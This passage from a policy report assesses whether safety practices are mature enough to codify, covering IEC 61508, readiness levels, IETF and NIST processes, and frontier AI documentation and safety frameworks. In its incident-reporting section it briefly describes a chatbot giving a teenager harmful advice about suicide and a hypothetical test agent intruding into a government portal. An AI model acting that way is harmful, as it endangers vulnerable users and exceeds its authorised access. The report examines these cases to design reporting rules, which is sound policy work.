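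| Level | Failures per demand, below | Demands needed (95% / 99% confidence) | Failures per hour, below | Hours needed (95% / 99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 / 46 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 / 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 / 460 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million / 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 / 4,600 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million / 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 / 46,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million / 460 million |

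Every figure at 95% confidence follows from the rule of three. The 300 million hours for SIL 4 are about 34,000 years, close to the boiler target of 30,000. According to Analog Devices, the standard's own table requires ten times as many hours for continuous operation, with 30 million for SIL 2, possibly because a component is only part of a safety function and should account for only part of the permitted risk.

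The hours alone are not enough. Omron, a maker of automation equipment, summarises the main conditions in the standard:

- The firm must collect failure data adequately, and the claimed failure rate must have a sufficient statistical basis.
- If the new conditions of use differ in any way from the old ones, analysis and testing must show that hidden design faults are unlikely enough for the required SIL.
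- The assessment must take account of how complex and novel the component is, how much the system relies on it, and what would happen if it failed.
- The firm may use only those functions and interfaces of the component that meet the conditions.

The 61508 Association's *Proven in Use* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding". It notes that users need a formal system for gathering reliability data, and that they remain responsible even if a supplier does the assessment. An IEC technical specification (2016) covers proven-in-use claims for existing software only at SIL 1 and SIL 2.

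Ladkin and Littlewood still find that many firms want only to "put in the numbers". They describe a client with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, far more than the table requires for SIL 3. Strictly, the calculation applies only if future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones, the failure rate is constant, each run is independent of earlier runs, and no failure went undetected. An operating system that runs for months and never receives the same sequence of inputs twice can hardly meet these conditions. A protection device that resets itself after each use is more likely to meet them.

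Few real records will fully meet such strict conditions. Ignoring the others would waste evidence, but an assessor has good reason to give them less weight. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls evaluating a company's claim that its software was suitable for new American reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. Fifty failure-free years at a single site would support an upper bound of only about 6% on the yearly chance of failure. Even a hundred such sites would lower that bound only to 1 in 1,700, and that assumes a reactor would use the software in the same way.

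### Learning without disasters

Industries in which disasters are rare cannot wait for enough of them to draw conclusions, so they study smaller events. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misinterpreted a rising water-level reading and cut back the emergency cooling water. They discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes, and nothing was damaged because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. In early 1978, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could expose the core.

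The near miss at Davis-Besse had already shown that a relief valve could stick open and that operators could mistakenly respond by cutting back the water, but this warning did not reach the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open there, the operators made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted. A count of accidents taken the day before would have given no sign of this danger.

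Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied near misses systematically through precursor analysis. Analysts take a real event, enter the equipment that failed into a model of the plant, and calculate the probability that the remaining defences would also have failed. Suppose a boiler's relief valve sticks and the only remaining protection fails once in 50 demands. The event then counts as a 2% chance of an explosion, and fifty such events would represent the same expected harm as one explosion. The method depends on the model, so if the analysts have overlooked a way an accident could happen, their figure will be too low.

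Data on components accumulate faster than data on accidents. If a thousand plants each test one relief valve a year, they produce 3,000 demands in three years. If every valve opens, that is enough to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 per demand. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, has published a guideline for using operating data to update failure rates and decide how often to test safety systems.

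Engineers can multiply the failure rates of separate components to estimate how often they will fail together, but only if the failures are independent. If a valve fails once in 1,000 demands and a monitor once in 100, independence would mean that both fail once in 100,000. But deposits in the water might disable both. Littlewood and Strigini report the same problem with backup software, where programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

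Incident investigation helps to correct these models because investigators may find that an event happened by a route nobody had considered. Investigation depends on people reporting their mistakes, which is also why a common format for AI incident reports would be useful. A rise in reported near misses may mean that a plant has become more dangerous or that its staff have become more honest, so the number of reports is a poor measure of safety.

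### The circularity objection

Requiring a track record can prevent one from forming. If legislators wait for experience with the monitor, and plant owners wait for a law before they buy one, nobody gains any experience. The lowest technical standard in German law, which requires proof in practice, would then never cover the monitor.

Some practices avoid this circular problem because firms adopt them voluntarily. One tugboat company supplied radios before any court required them, and four plants bought the valve monitor. But firms have less reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect other people. The objection is therefore strongest for these precautions, which are also the ones for which a law is most necessary.

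The usual reply is to begin with a pilot and expand in stages. A regulator might require the monitor at 100 plants, then 1,000, then 10,000, with each stage lasting three years. Total exposure would grow from 300 system-years to 3,300 and then to 33,300. If no monitor fails, the upper bound on the failure rate falls from 1 in 100 a year to 1 in 1,100 and then to 1 in 11,100. The programme would accumulate this exposure in nine years, while the original four plants would have needed more than 8,000. A standards body can support such a programme with a trial document.

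The early stages are risky because, after the pilot, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100 a year. At that rate, the second stage would produce about 30 failures. Staged adoption is therefore reasonable when a failure does limited damage, for example if plants keep the old valve when they add the monitor. The pilot should include poorly run plants as well as enthusiastic volunteers, and the regulator should decide beforehand which results would stop the expansion.

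A pilot program is less useful when failures could be catastrophic from the first day. British regulators certified the Airbus A320, which depends on digital flight controls, although a senior official at the aviation authority conceded that the authority could not fully verify the software. According to *Design for Validation*, which reports this, many signs suggest that the step was premature. Littlewood and Strigini accept that society may set a lower requirement at the start of a system's life. They argue that it should make this choice openly, as a decision about acceptable risk, without overstating what the technical evidence proves.

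### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

Even a long period without a catastrophe may be weak evidence that a practice works, because catastrophes are rare anyway. Suppose that boilers without the monitor explode once in 10,000 system-years, and that the monitor either makes explosions ten times rarer or has no effect. After 1,000 system-years, the probability of having seen no explosion is 99% if the monitor works and about 90% if it doesn't. Someone who was 50% confident at the start that the monitor works should now be only 52% confident. After 30,000 system-years without an explosion, those probabilities are 74% and 5%, and the same person should be about 94% confident.

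This calculation also assumes that nothing else changed, such as the age of the boilers. And a record can be good until a hidden fault appears. Littlewood and Strigini note that the Bell telephone system's switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

A committee can learn more from the occasions when a practice was needed than from total operating time. If valves stuck 60 times and the monitor shut off the burner every time, then by the rule of three the monitor's failure rate is at most about 5% per demand, with 95% confidence. That limit is loose, but it is based on 60 real tests of the monitor, while thousands of years of operation without an accident might include none.

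## What do readiness levels add?

A practice has no track record until it enters service. Before then, a committee can judge only drawings, bench tests and prototypes, and it may need to compare the valve monitor with rival devices at an earlier stage. Readiness levels rank this evidence on a scale.

### The nine levels

NASA devised the best-known scale, the technology readiness level (TRL), to judge whether a technology was mature enough to use in space. It began this work in the 1970s, according to *A holistic framework for assessing the uptake potential of EU-funded security research* (van der Lee, Peters and colleagues, 2025), although the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels* dates the scale's introduction to the 1980s. The scale had seven levels at first and later nine. The EU's research programme adopted it in 2014. The table gives the EU's definitions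 and applies them to the monitor.

| TRL | EU definition | What it could mean for the valve monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Researchers find that a stuck valve leaves a recognisable pressure pattern |
| 2 | Technology concept formulated | An engineer proposes a device that looks for the pattern and shuts off the burner |
| 3 | Experimental proof of concept | A rough sensor picks up the pattern on one valve |
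| 4 | Technology validated in lab | Sensor, software and burner switch work together on a bench |
| 5 | Technology validated in relevant environment | The same parts work on a test boiler with hot, dirty steam |
| 6 | Technology demonstrated in relevant environment | A nearly complete prototype catches stuck valves on the test boiler |
| 7 | System prototype demonstration in operational environment | The prototype runs at a working plant |
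| 8 | System complete and qualified | The final design passes its acceptance tests |
| 9 | Actual system proven in operational environment | The finished monitor does its job in ordinary service |

NASA ties each level to evidence. For TRL 1, NASA's *Technology Readiness Level Definitions* requires a peer-reviewed publication of the underlying research. Around the middle of the scale, engineers must have documented what the relevant environment is. TRL 9 requires documented results from an actual mission, according to the version of the table in the National Academies' *A Constrained Space Exploration Technology Program* (2008).

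NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, a handbook appendix, describes a TRL as basically a performance history. Assessors establish what the engineers built, at what scale, and in what environment they tested it. This is simple in principle, but the terms are ambiguous. NASA observes that everyone knows what a "breadboard" is but people define it differently, and that an environment relevant to one application may be irrelevant to another. For example, a monitor that has passed a clean-steam test reaches TRL 5 if assessors accept clean steam as relevant, but stays at TRL 4 if they think valves stick because of deposits. NASA recommends agreeing on definitions first and then relying on an experienced, well-balanced team.

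Practices that are not devices can also have a readiness level. An inspection procedure might reach TRL 4 when inspectors use it to find planted cracks in a workshop, and TRL 7 when they try it at a working plant.

After two years at four plants, the monitor has a fair claim to TRL 9. But a TRL shows only that something has worked, and where, not how reliably it works. NASA's description of TRL 9 for hardware requires the final product to have operated successfully in an actual mission, so one mission could be enough. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, a single success is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 95%.

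### A level belongs to one environment

Suppose a shipping company wants to install the monitor on vessels that roll and vibrate. NASA calls a technology already proven elsewhere a heritage system. If its architecture and environment have changed, NASA initially drops it from TRL 9 to TRL 5. Analysis may show that the new conditions are close enough to the old ones for TRL 6 or 7. The monitor would then have one level for power plants and another for ships. Van der Lee and colleagues make the same point about technologies with several intended applications.

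A legislator who reads "TRL 9" without knowing which environment the rating applies to can easily write too broad a rule. The environment also includes people who attack the technology. When the collision attack on SHA-1 became practical, the software had not changed, but its readiness level for signing documents should have fallen that day. NASA's rule on changes of environment covers this case only if assessors count attackers' new knowledge as such a change, and they should do so for security practices.

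Integration can lower a level too. A system is only as mature as its least mature part, so a proven monitor connected to an experimental burner switch at TRL 4 makes a TRL 4 system. If engineers have never run the parts together, the level is lower still, and assessors have to judge how much lower. Van der Lee and colleagues add that when a firm replaces one component, it is unclear from the scale whether assessors have to look at every component again or only at the new one.

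### What a high level leaves out

The EU found that many of the security technologies it had funded went unused. A technology may reach TRL 9 and still have no manufacturer or buyer. Van der Lee and colleagues blame several obstacles that the scale does not cover, including differing national laws, unclear intellectual property rights and a market in which public authorities are the main customers. Such obstacles matter for safety rules because a law that requires a device nobody can supply will either go unenforced or shut plants down.

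The scale also does not measure how hard the next step will be. Van der Lee and colleagues cite one estimate that the move from TRL 7 to TRL 9 accounts for 90% of the cost. Projects do not always move upwards, since a flaw that appears in early manufacturing can send engineers back to research. Software is harder to grade than hardware because it has few physical properties to measure, and the scale dates from a time when NASA cared mostly about hardware.

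Readiness levels don't measure how a practice affects harm, which is their most serious omission for codifying safety. Forced password changes, for example, had run reliably in ordinary use for years, so an assessor could reasonably have rated them TRL 9, even though Zhang and colleagues found that they often failed to shut out an attacker who knew an old password.

A defender of the scale could reply that the assessor chose the wrong function. If password expiry is meant to shut out attackers, making users change their passwords does not prove that it works. This is right, but the scale then depends on a decision made outside it. Somebody has to define the function as preventing a particular harm and find a valid way to measure that. Most of the assessment then consists of that measurement, and the level adds little.

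### More scales

One response to these gaps is to add more scales. MultiRATE, an EU-funded project on security technology, combines seven: technology, society, security, law and ethics, integration, commercialisation and manufacturing. Unzueta, Darra and colleagues (2026) describe its web calculator in *The MultiRATE Holistic Readiness Level framework for civil security technologies*. For most scales, users rate each item from "Nothing" to "Fully", and a level counts as fully achieved above 80%. The calculator then averages the results into four overall levels, from concept to market-ready product.

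The security scale comes closest to measuring harm, since each step up is supposed to make security incidents less likely or less severe. Many of its 41 indicators are about testing. But the indicators record a firm's precautions and tests, not whether those precautions prevent incidents in service.

Averaging is the weakest part of the method. Readiness levels are ordinal, so the steps between them need not be equal. If 90% of the cost falls between TRL 7 and TRL 9, a technology at TRL 7 is two levels from the end but still has most of its cost ahead. Unzueta and colleagues report the criticism that arithmetic on such scores creates false precision. They average percentages of completed items instead of level numbers, but those percentages also start from rough ratings. With equal weights, a product that scored 100% on six scales and 30% on security would average 90%. The calculator also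 charts the separate scores, and a safety committee should read that chart and ignore the average.

Outside experts tested the calculator and found many of the concepts complex, the wording confusing and the graphs hard to interpret. They also suspected errors in the result when the integration or manufacturing scale did not apply. The published article had two peer reviewers by May 2026, and both approved it with reservations. The trials tested whether people could use the tool and whether they found it helpful. It is not yet known whether products with high scores prevent more harm.

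Lavin and Renard adapted the levels to machine learning in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (2020). They argue that developers usually rush machine-learning systems and could learn from the discipline of spacecraft engineering. A later version, *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), begins at Level 0, before any experiments and sometimes before any data exist. To leave Level 0, a team must state its principles, hypotheses and research plans, with references to the literature, and report on the readiness of its data. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) compares seven such scales and finds a Level 0 only in this one.

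Data readiness is a useful addition. Suppose the valve monitor's software learns only from recordings of new valves in clean water. It could pass every bench test and still miss an old valve full of deposits. A reviewer who asked about the recordings would notice this problem before anyone built the device.

### NIST's standardization readiness

Even a fully mature technology may not need a standard, or there may be nobody to write one. NIST has therefore proposed a broader framework for deciding when to begin standardization. *Standardization Readiness* groups the considerations under technology, market and community, and includes expert capacity in all three.

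- Under technology, assessors look at the TRL, at rival technologies that might overtake this one, and at whether experts agree on what to measure and are able to measure it.
- Under market, they count the products, companies and suppliers, and check for regulations and patents.
- Under community, they find out whether the intended users want a standard and whether the technology raises safety or other social concerns.
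- Under capacity, they check that enough experts, from enough countries and interests, have committed themselves to the work.

In *Standardization Readiness and its Application*, a NIST presentation, Allocca (2024) sets separate minimum yes-or-no gates for technology, market and community. If the answer is no, the assessors write down what is missing. Capacity has a written assessment but no gate. Allocca calls the framework an "evolving concept".

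The presentation includes a worked example, a proposal to define metrics for basic quantum technologies such as qubits (the units of information in a quantum computer) and single-photon sources.

The assessors passed the technology gate because scientists understand these devices' characteristics well, and national measurement institutes and other laboratories can measure many of them. They passed the market gate because the institutes already offered some testing services and were developing others. At the community gate, they noted that the institutes were ready to take part, suppliers wanted their devices characterised, and governments wanted assurance for the products. On capacity, experts from institutes in Germany, Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea were willing to help.

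The "yes" for technology came with a warning that many metrics had met the gate but others had not, and that the scope should cover only "aspects that are technically ready". A committee that saw only the "yes" might have tried to define every metric at once. The assessors would have given a more useful answer if they had applied the gate to each metric separately.

The three gates also depend heavily on the same organisations, the national institutes, which make the measurements, sell the tests, support the standard and provide the experts. They are probably the right organisations to consult, but their four contributions are not four independent pieces of evidence. The suppliers' interest is more independent evidence, since they would have to pay for the tests.

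Allocca reports that the quantum work led to approval of a new joint technical committee. She adds that the assessment was necessary for a roadmap but not sufficient.

The market gate can lead assessors to the wrong decision about a safety practice. Allocca reminds assessors that standards exist to give fair access to the world market while stimulating innovation, but a standard for tugboat radios, proposed in 1928, might have failed for lack of demand. The gate is still useful for safety when only one manufacturer makes the valve monitor, because the committee should worry about giving that company a monopoly. NIST also warns against standards that merely endorse a front-runner. The committee can address this by specifying how quickly a device must detect a stuck valve and leaving the design open.

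### What the IETF requires

The IETF's own rules contradict the claim in NIST's paper that the IETF requires a minimum number of products on the market before it starts a standard.

*Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), better known as RFC 2026, set out the procedure the IETF still relies on. A specification could pass through three levels, called Proposed Standard, Draft Standard and Standard. The IETF usually requires no implementation or operational experience for a Proposed Standard, as Kolkman explains in a later clarification, but the specification must be stable, have resolved the known design choices and have received significant review. A Draft Standard needed at least two interoperable implementations from different code bases, and a Standard needed widespread use.

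In 2011 the IETF merged the upper two levels into one, called Internet Standard. Housley, Crocker and Burger (2011), in *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels*, list four criteria for it:

- At least two independent implementations work together, with widespread deployment and successful operational experience.
- The specification has no known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with existing ones.
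- It has no unused features that make implementation much more complex.
- If the technology requires a patent licence, at least two parties have separately obtained and used one.

NIST may have treated the last step of the process as the first. RFC 2026 lists "prior implementation and testing" among its goals. Carpenter (2008), in *RFC 2026 practice*, quotes the RFC's rule that several independent parties must implement and test a candidate before it can become an Internet Standard. The candidate can reach that stage without anyone selling a product.

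The IETF's steering group may make an exception at the first level and require experience in advance if a specification would materially affect the core internet protocols or could have a significant operational impact. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft that would replace both sets of rules, keeps the general rule and the exception. A version dated 1 July 2026 had reached the working group's last call for comments, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*. Safety committees could sensibly adopt a similar exception and demand more evidence where a bad rule would do more damage.

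In practice, a document's level is a poor guide to its maturity. Housley and colleagues report that the vast majority of specifications never advance beyond Proposed Standard. Kolkman notes that most popular IETF protocols remain at that level, although many have long been stable and heavily used. The IETF did not carry out the annual reviews that RFC 2026 required and abolished them in 2011, which suggests that a scale goes out of date unless someone has a reason to maintain it.

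The IETF now accepts deployment and use as sufficient proof that implementations work together. That is reasonable for a communication protocol, because it is obvious when two programs cannot exchange messages. The same rule would be a mistake for the valve monitor, which could be installed in ten thousand plants without anyone learning whether it prevents explosions. The requirement for two independent implementations is easier to apply to the monitor. If two manufacturers can independently build a working monitor from the text alone, the text is at least clear enough to follow.

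### NIST's priorities for AI

NIST used a less formal method in its July 2024 plan for AI standards. It considered four things about each topic:

- whether experts and stakeholders had identified a well-defined and widely recognised need for an international standard
- whether global involvement would substantially improve the standard or its adoption
- whether timely delivery would make the standard much more useful
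- whether enough scientific work existed, or could be done, to make it technically robust.

Only the last criterion is about maturity. The others are about need, participation and urgency, so a topic's rank reflects both how much people want a standard and how well anyone could write one.

NIST then sorted the topics into three tiers. The first tier covers topics that are urgent and ready to standardize, including terminology, testing methods, risk management, security and privacy, and incident response plans. The second tier covers topics that need more scientific work or maturity, including measures of energy use, test datasets and conformity assessment (checking whether a product or firm meets a standard). Conformity assessment is in this tier mainly because a standard has to exist before anyone can check compliance with it. The third tier covers topics that need significant foundational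 work, including explaining a system's output, arranging how people and AI systems work together, and comparing the performance of AI hardware.

NIST put each topic in one tier even when its parts were at different stages. For example, it placed methods for showing where digital content comes from in the first tier. Recording the origin in a file's metadata may be mature enough for a standard, but watermarks and the detection of synthetic content need more study. Testing is also in the first tier, yet NIST thought that more work might be needed before anyone could standardise red teaming or measure how effective and robust a risk mitigation is. A safety standard needs that last measurement most, and a reader who saw only the list of tiers would think it was ready.

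NIST says it applied the criteria qualitatively. It published no scores or thresholds, so an outsider cannot reconstruct why it put a topic in one tier and not the next. It expects needs and knowledge to change, and it wants a more rigorous method, which it and others were already considering. Allocca's gates, presented the same month, look like part of that effort. The April 2025 edition made only minor editorial updates, and NIST's page for the plan still listed that edition in March 2026.

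A more rigorous method could start by having two teams rate the same topics separately. If they often disagreed, the definitions would need work. To test whether the ratings predict anything, NIST could also record them and check five years later whether the topics it called ready had produced standards that people used and did not have to rewrite.

### How the scales relate to the other tests

Each scale overlaps with some of the other four tests of maturity, as the table shows.

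| Scale | Agreement | Measured effect on harm | Threat model | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Only among the assessors | Only if assessors define the function as preventing harm | Only through the choice of environment | Documented operation at TRL 9, with no minimum exposure |
| NIST's standardization readiness | Users, interests and experts | Covers whether performance is measurable, not whether harm falls | No separate check | Maturity and number of products |
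| Internet Standard | Consensus after at least four weeks of review | None; working together is the goal | No separate check | Widespread and successful use |
| NIST's AI criteria | A widely recognised need | Covers the scientific basis, not the effect | Reassessment as knowledge changes | None required |

Given these overlaps, a committee should not count the same evidence twice. If the monitor reaches TRL 9 because of its two years at four plants, the level adds no evidence beyond that track record.

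Readiness levels are most useful for rejecting proposals early. A practice at TRL 3 has worked only in an experiment, and requiring it by law would be reckless in almost any field. To assign a level, engineers must also describe the environment in which they tested a device, which sales brochures often omit. The levels are much less useful for approving a practice, because none of the four scales requires proof that fewer people get hurt. A committee given a proposal marked "TRL 9" should therefore also ask in what environment the practice was tested, what harm it is supposed to prevent, and how often it has prevented that harm when needed.

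## Are documentation, incident reporting and risk-management processes for frontier AI mature?

Frontier AI developers publish documents about their models, and many publish a policy on severe risks. Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents. Because these practices are in regular use, they would score fairly high on a readiness scale. But there is little evidence of how much they reduce harm, and practitioners agree much more on their outline than on the details.

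| Test | Documentation of models and datasets | Incident reporting | Frontier safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | On a common format, less on what it must contain | On the need, not on what counts as an incident | On the main headings, not on how much risk is acceptable |
| Validated measure | None for its effect on harm | None, and few reports lead to visible action | None for their effect on harm |
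| Stable threat model | Hardly needed for a format | Needed for deciding what to report, not for the format | No, since developers track different risks |
| Track record | Wide but uneven use | Mostly voluntary reports, with few from developers | Short, with major commitments already withdrawn |
| Readiness | High for models, low for whole systems | Databases in use, but with incompatible fields | In use, but without a shared way to estimate risk |
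| Ready to codify | The format | The format and a basic duty to report | Governance and disclosure, but not risk limits |

### Model cards and system cards

Developers usually document a model with a model card, which describes what the model is for, how they trained and tested it, and where it tends to fail. Researchers proposed the format in 2019. A system card covers a larger product, such as a chatbot with its filters and tools.

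The Oxford-led review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers have widely adopted such documents but complete them unevenly. One study it cites found that developers were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. A safety engineer would probably read the last two first. Developers sometimes publish no document at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

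### NIST's zero draft

NIST is trying to standardize this uneven practice. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are detailed proposals for a standards committee to start from. NIST had heard complaints that AI standards take too long and that they need expertise standards committees often lack, two problems that are hard to address together. For each topic, NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, issues a draft, revises it and submits the result to a standards body. Anyone can comment by email, so a hospital or a small company can influence the text without paying engineers to attend years of meetings.

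The pilot covers two topics, documentation and a general framework for testing AI. In July 2026 NIST published the documentation draft, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026). NIST took comments until 16 September and plans to revise the text in response. It will then send the document to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. If the subcommittee accepts the project, NIST will be one of many contributors and the text may change again. A project that began in early 2027 and used ISO's full 36 months would produce a standard in early 2030.

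Industry broadly supports the plan. Amironesei and Dunietz report strong indications from many stakeholders, especially companies, that a standard would make documentation cheaper to write and easier to use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business association, praised the earlier outline and thought public-facing documentation could benefit from more standardization. This standard would also require very little of companies, which gives them an obvious reason to welcome it.

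The template for models has eight main fields. Only the first, which identifies the model, is required. A field on governance is recommended, and the other six, including those on training, intended use and evaluation, are optional. A developer could therefore conform with a document that identifies its model correctly and reports no tests. The strict rules are mostly about structure. For example, a developer who includes test results must put them in the evaluation field.

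Amironesei and Dunietz kept the template flexible so that it would suit every kind of organisation and model. An appendix contains a stricter default version, which recommends reporting evaluation methods and results but leaves it optional to report on outside evaluations or on whether the results are reproducible. An organisation may use a different version if this one does not suit it. An industry could also write its own, for instance for medical models, and make the evaluation field compulsory.

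When a practice's format has matured before its content, it is sensible to standardize the format first. A common structure lets readers compare models now, and later versions of the standard can require more. But buyers may take "conforms to the standard" to mean that somebody tested the model carefully.

### Why the draft leaves out whole systems

The proposed standard's original topic could have covered complete AI systems, but NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) proposed narrowing it to datasets and models. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation practices for systems are "less mature" and that a standard for them would have too little literature to build on. They define a model as its architecture and parameters alone, so the template does not cover a filter that blocks questions about weapons, even if the developer always supplies it with the model.

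If a developer weakens that filter without changing the model, the model's documentation can remain accurate and complete even though the product has become more dangerous.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, objected to the narrow scope. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group argued that many of AI's most significant risks arise from how components interact. It had found several research frameworks for documenting systems, and called the field "emerging but essential". The word "emerging" tends to support NIST's judgement that the practice is not ready. But the objection also shows that a standard that covers only models can do little to establish whether a product is safe.

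It is also unclear how much documentation helps. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to design documents that observably reduce risk rather than only increase transparency. Researchers could test part of this by offering two groups of engineers a model that is unsuitable for a certain job, giving only one group a completed template, and counting how many in each group notice the problem. Until such tests are run, a committee has good grounds for standardizing the format, but its case for claiming that the format makes AI safer is weak.

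### What counts as an incident?

Documentation mostly describes what a developer knew before release. Incident reports record what went wrong after release and could supply the track record that most AI safety practices lack.

Public databases of AI incidents include the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Outside the European Union, reporting is largely voluntary. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the databases therefore favour prominent cases of misuse and contain too few failures by developers. The databases also use incompatible fields, which makes it hard to combine them or to trace a reported harm to the safeguard that failed. A common data format, such as the one NIST is editing, would help with this incompatibility and is the most mature part of incident reporting.

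Deciding what to report is harder, because there is no shared definition of a reportable incident. Some harms don't happen at a single moment. Ziosi and colleagues mention a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Over months of separate chats, ChatGPT had given him harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. If a rule defined an incident as a discrete event, a developer could argue that no single chat qualified, even though the whole history was plainly dangerous.

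AI agents raise a different set of questions, as the attacks on outside systems that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 suggest. Suppose that during a test an agent gets into a foreign government's health-insurance portal on 1 March. An engineer notices this in the logs on 20 March. The developer confirms on 5 April which portal it was, and tells the government on 10 April. If the law allows 15 days, the answer to whether the notice was late depends on when the clock starts:

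| The 15 days run from | Deadline | Notice on 10 April |
|---|---|---|
| The intrusion, 1 March | 16 March | 25 days late |
| The discovery, 20 March | 4 April | 6 days late |
| The confirmation, 5 April | 20 April | On time |

Discovery is probably the best starting point for the deadline for reporting an intrusion. If the deadline ran from the intrusion itself, a developer could be penalized for not reporting something it did not yet know about, and if it ran from confirmation, a developer could gain time by investigating slowly. Requiring a short first notice and a full report later would let the developer report promptly without sacrificing accuracy.

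The rule would also have to specify whether developers must report any unauthorised access or only cases where the agent copied or altered something. If it required proof of harm, the developer might never have to report the intrusion. It would need to name the report's recipient, which could be the portal's operator, the foreign government or a regulator in the developer's own country. It would also have to cover incidents during testing, because the agent in this example was not yet a product.

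More research will not answer most of these questions. For example, whether a 15-day deadline should run from discovery or confirmation is a policy choice that legislators can make now and change if it works badly.

Ziosi and colleagues cite research showing that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any observable response or correction. They mention proposals to require reports to include the steps taken to limit the damage, and to set up emergency procedures for withdrawing a faulty version. Regulators may also receive more reports than they can read, so a first rule could require developers to report only serious incidents, while they keep records of the rest in the same format for later study.

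### What the safety frameworks share

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies committed to publishing one. Stelling and colleagues found that twelve had done so and six had not. Other major developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither made the commitment nor published a framework.

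METR, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and the British government's AI safety institute have each described the elements these policies share. A typical policy explains how the company identifies and assesses risks, which capability thresholds call for stronger protection, what that protection might be, when the company would pause, and who makes the decisions. Nine of the twelve developers monitor two to four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons.

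Developers disagree about which risks to cover. Stelling and colleagues checked for four: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Only Google DeepMind covered them all. Most developers did not explain their omissions, but Cohere did, at least partly. It left out nuclear and radiological risks and the risk that AI systems act or replicate autonomously because it considered the research on them methodologically immature and often lacking a clear threat model.

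Cohere's argument resembles the case against codifying too early, but it supports a different conclusion. An immature threat model is a good reason to avoid writing a detailed rule about a danger, but not to stop looking for the danger, because weak research cannot show that the risk is small.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria to measure how far they fall short of established risk management. They took the criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the developer states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

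A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. Two researchers each gave initial scores for different parts of the frameworks, and two others reviewed all the scores.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere had the lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The study also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a developer would get by copying the best existing text on every criterion.

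| Part of risk management | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, who checks and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: which safeguards the developer will use | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: which risks it looks for and how | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: how large the risks are and how much is acceptable | 17% | 28% |

The median scores are about the same across areas, but the best scores differ a great deal. For most governance provisions, at least one developer has already written a fairly good version, but the others have not copied it. Seven of the twelve developers scored 0% on internal audit, although auditing is an old practice that requires no new discoveries about AI. In risk analysis, even the best existing texts are poor, and every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues suggest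 as one explanation that governance can follow precedents from other industries, while methods for analysing frontier AI risk may still be under development.

When median performance is low but the best is high, a standards committee could probably write a rule to spread an existing practice, but if even the best performance is low, it would probably have to invent one.

### How far to trust the scores

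The figures measure what companies wrote in their policies, so a developer would score well with a detailed policy it ignored, and badly if its engineers were careful but its policy was vague. Developers also get credit for making a commitment regardless of its quality, so a clear threshold could count even if it were far too high. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge these limitations.

The scores also depend on which documents are assessed. This assessment puts Meta (21%) slightly ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), whereas AI Lab Watch, a website that also considers other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both rankings could be right, but a legislator could not use either as a general measure of a company's safety.

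There are two further reasons to be cautious about the scores. First, the scorers work for SaferAI, whose researchers helped write the proposal behind the criteria. SaferAI also contributed to the framework of G42, which came third, as the study discloses. Second, the reviewers could see the first scores and discussed them until little disagreement remained, so the process does not show how closely two independent teams would have agreed. However, outsiders can check individual scores using the published quotations and reasons. The large contrast between governance and risk analysis is more convincing than a difference of one or two points between companies.

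### Commitments that did not last

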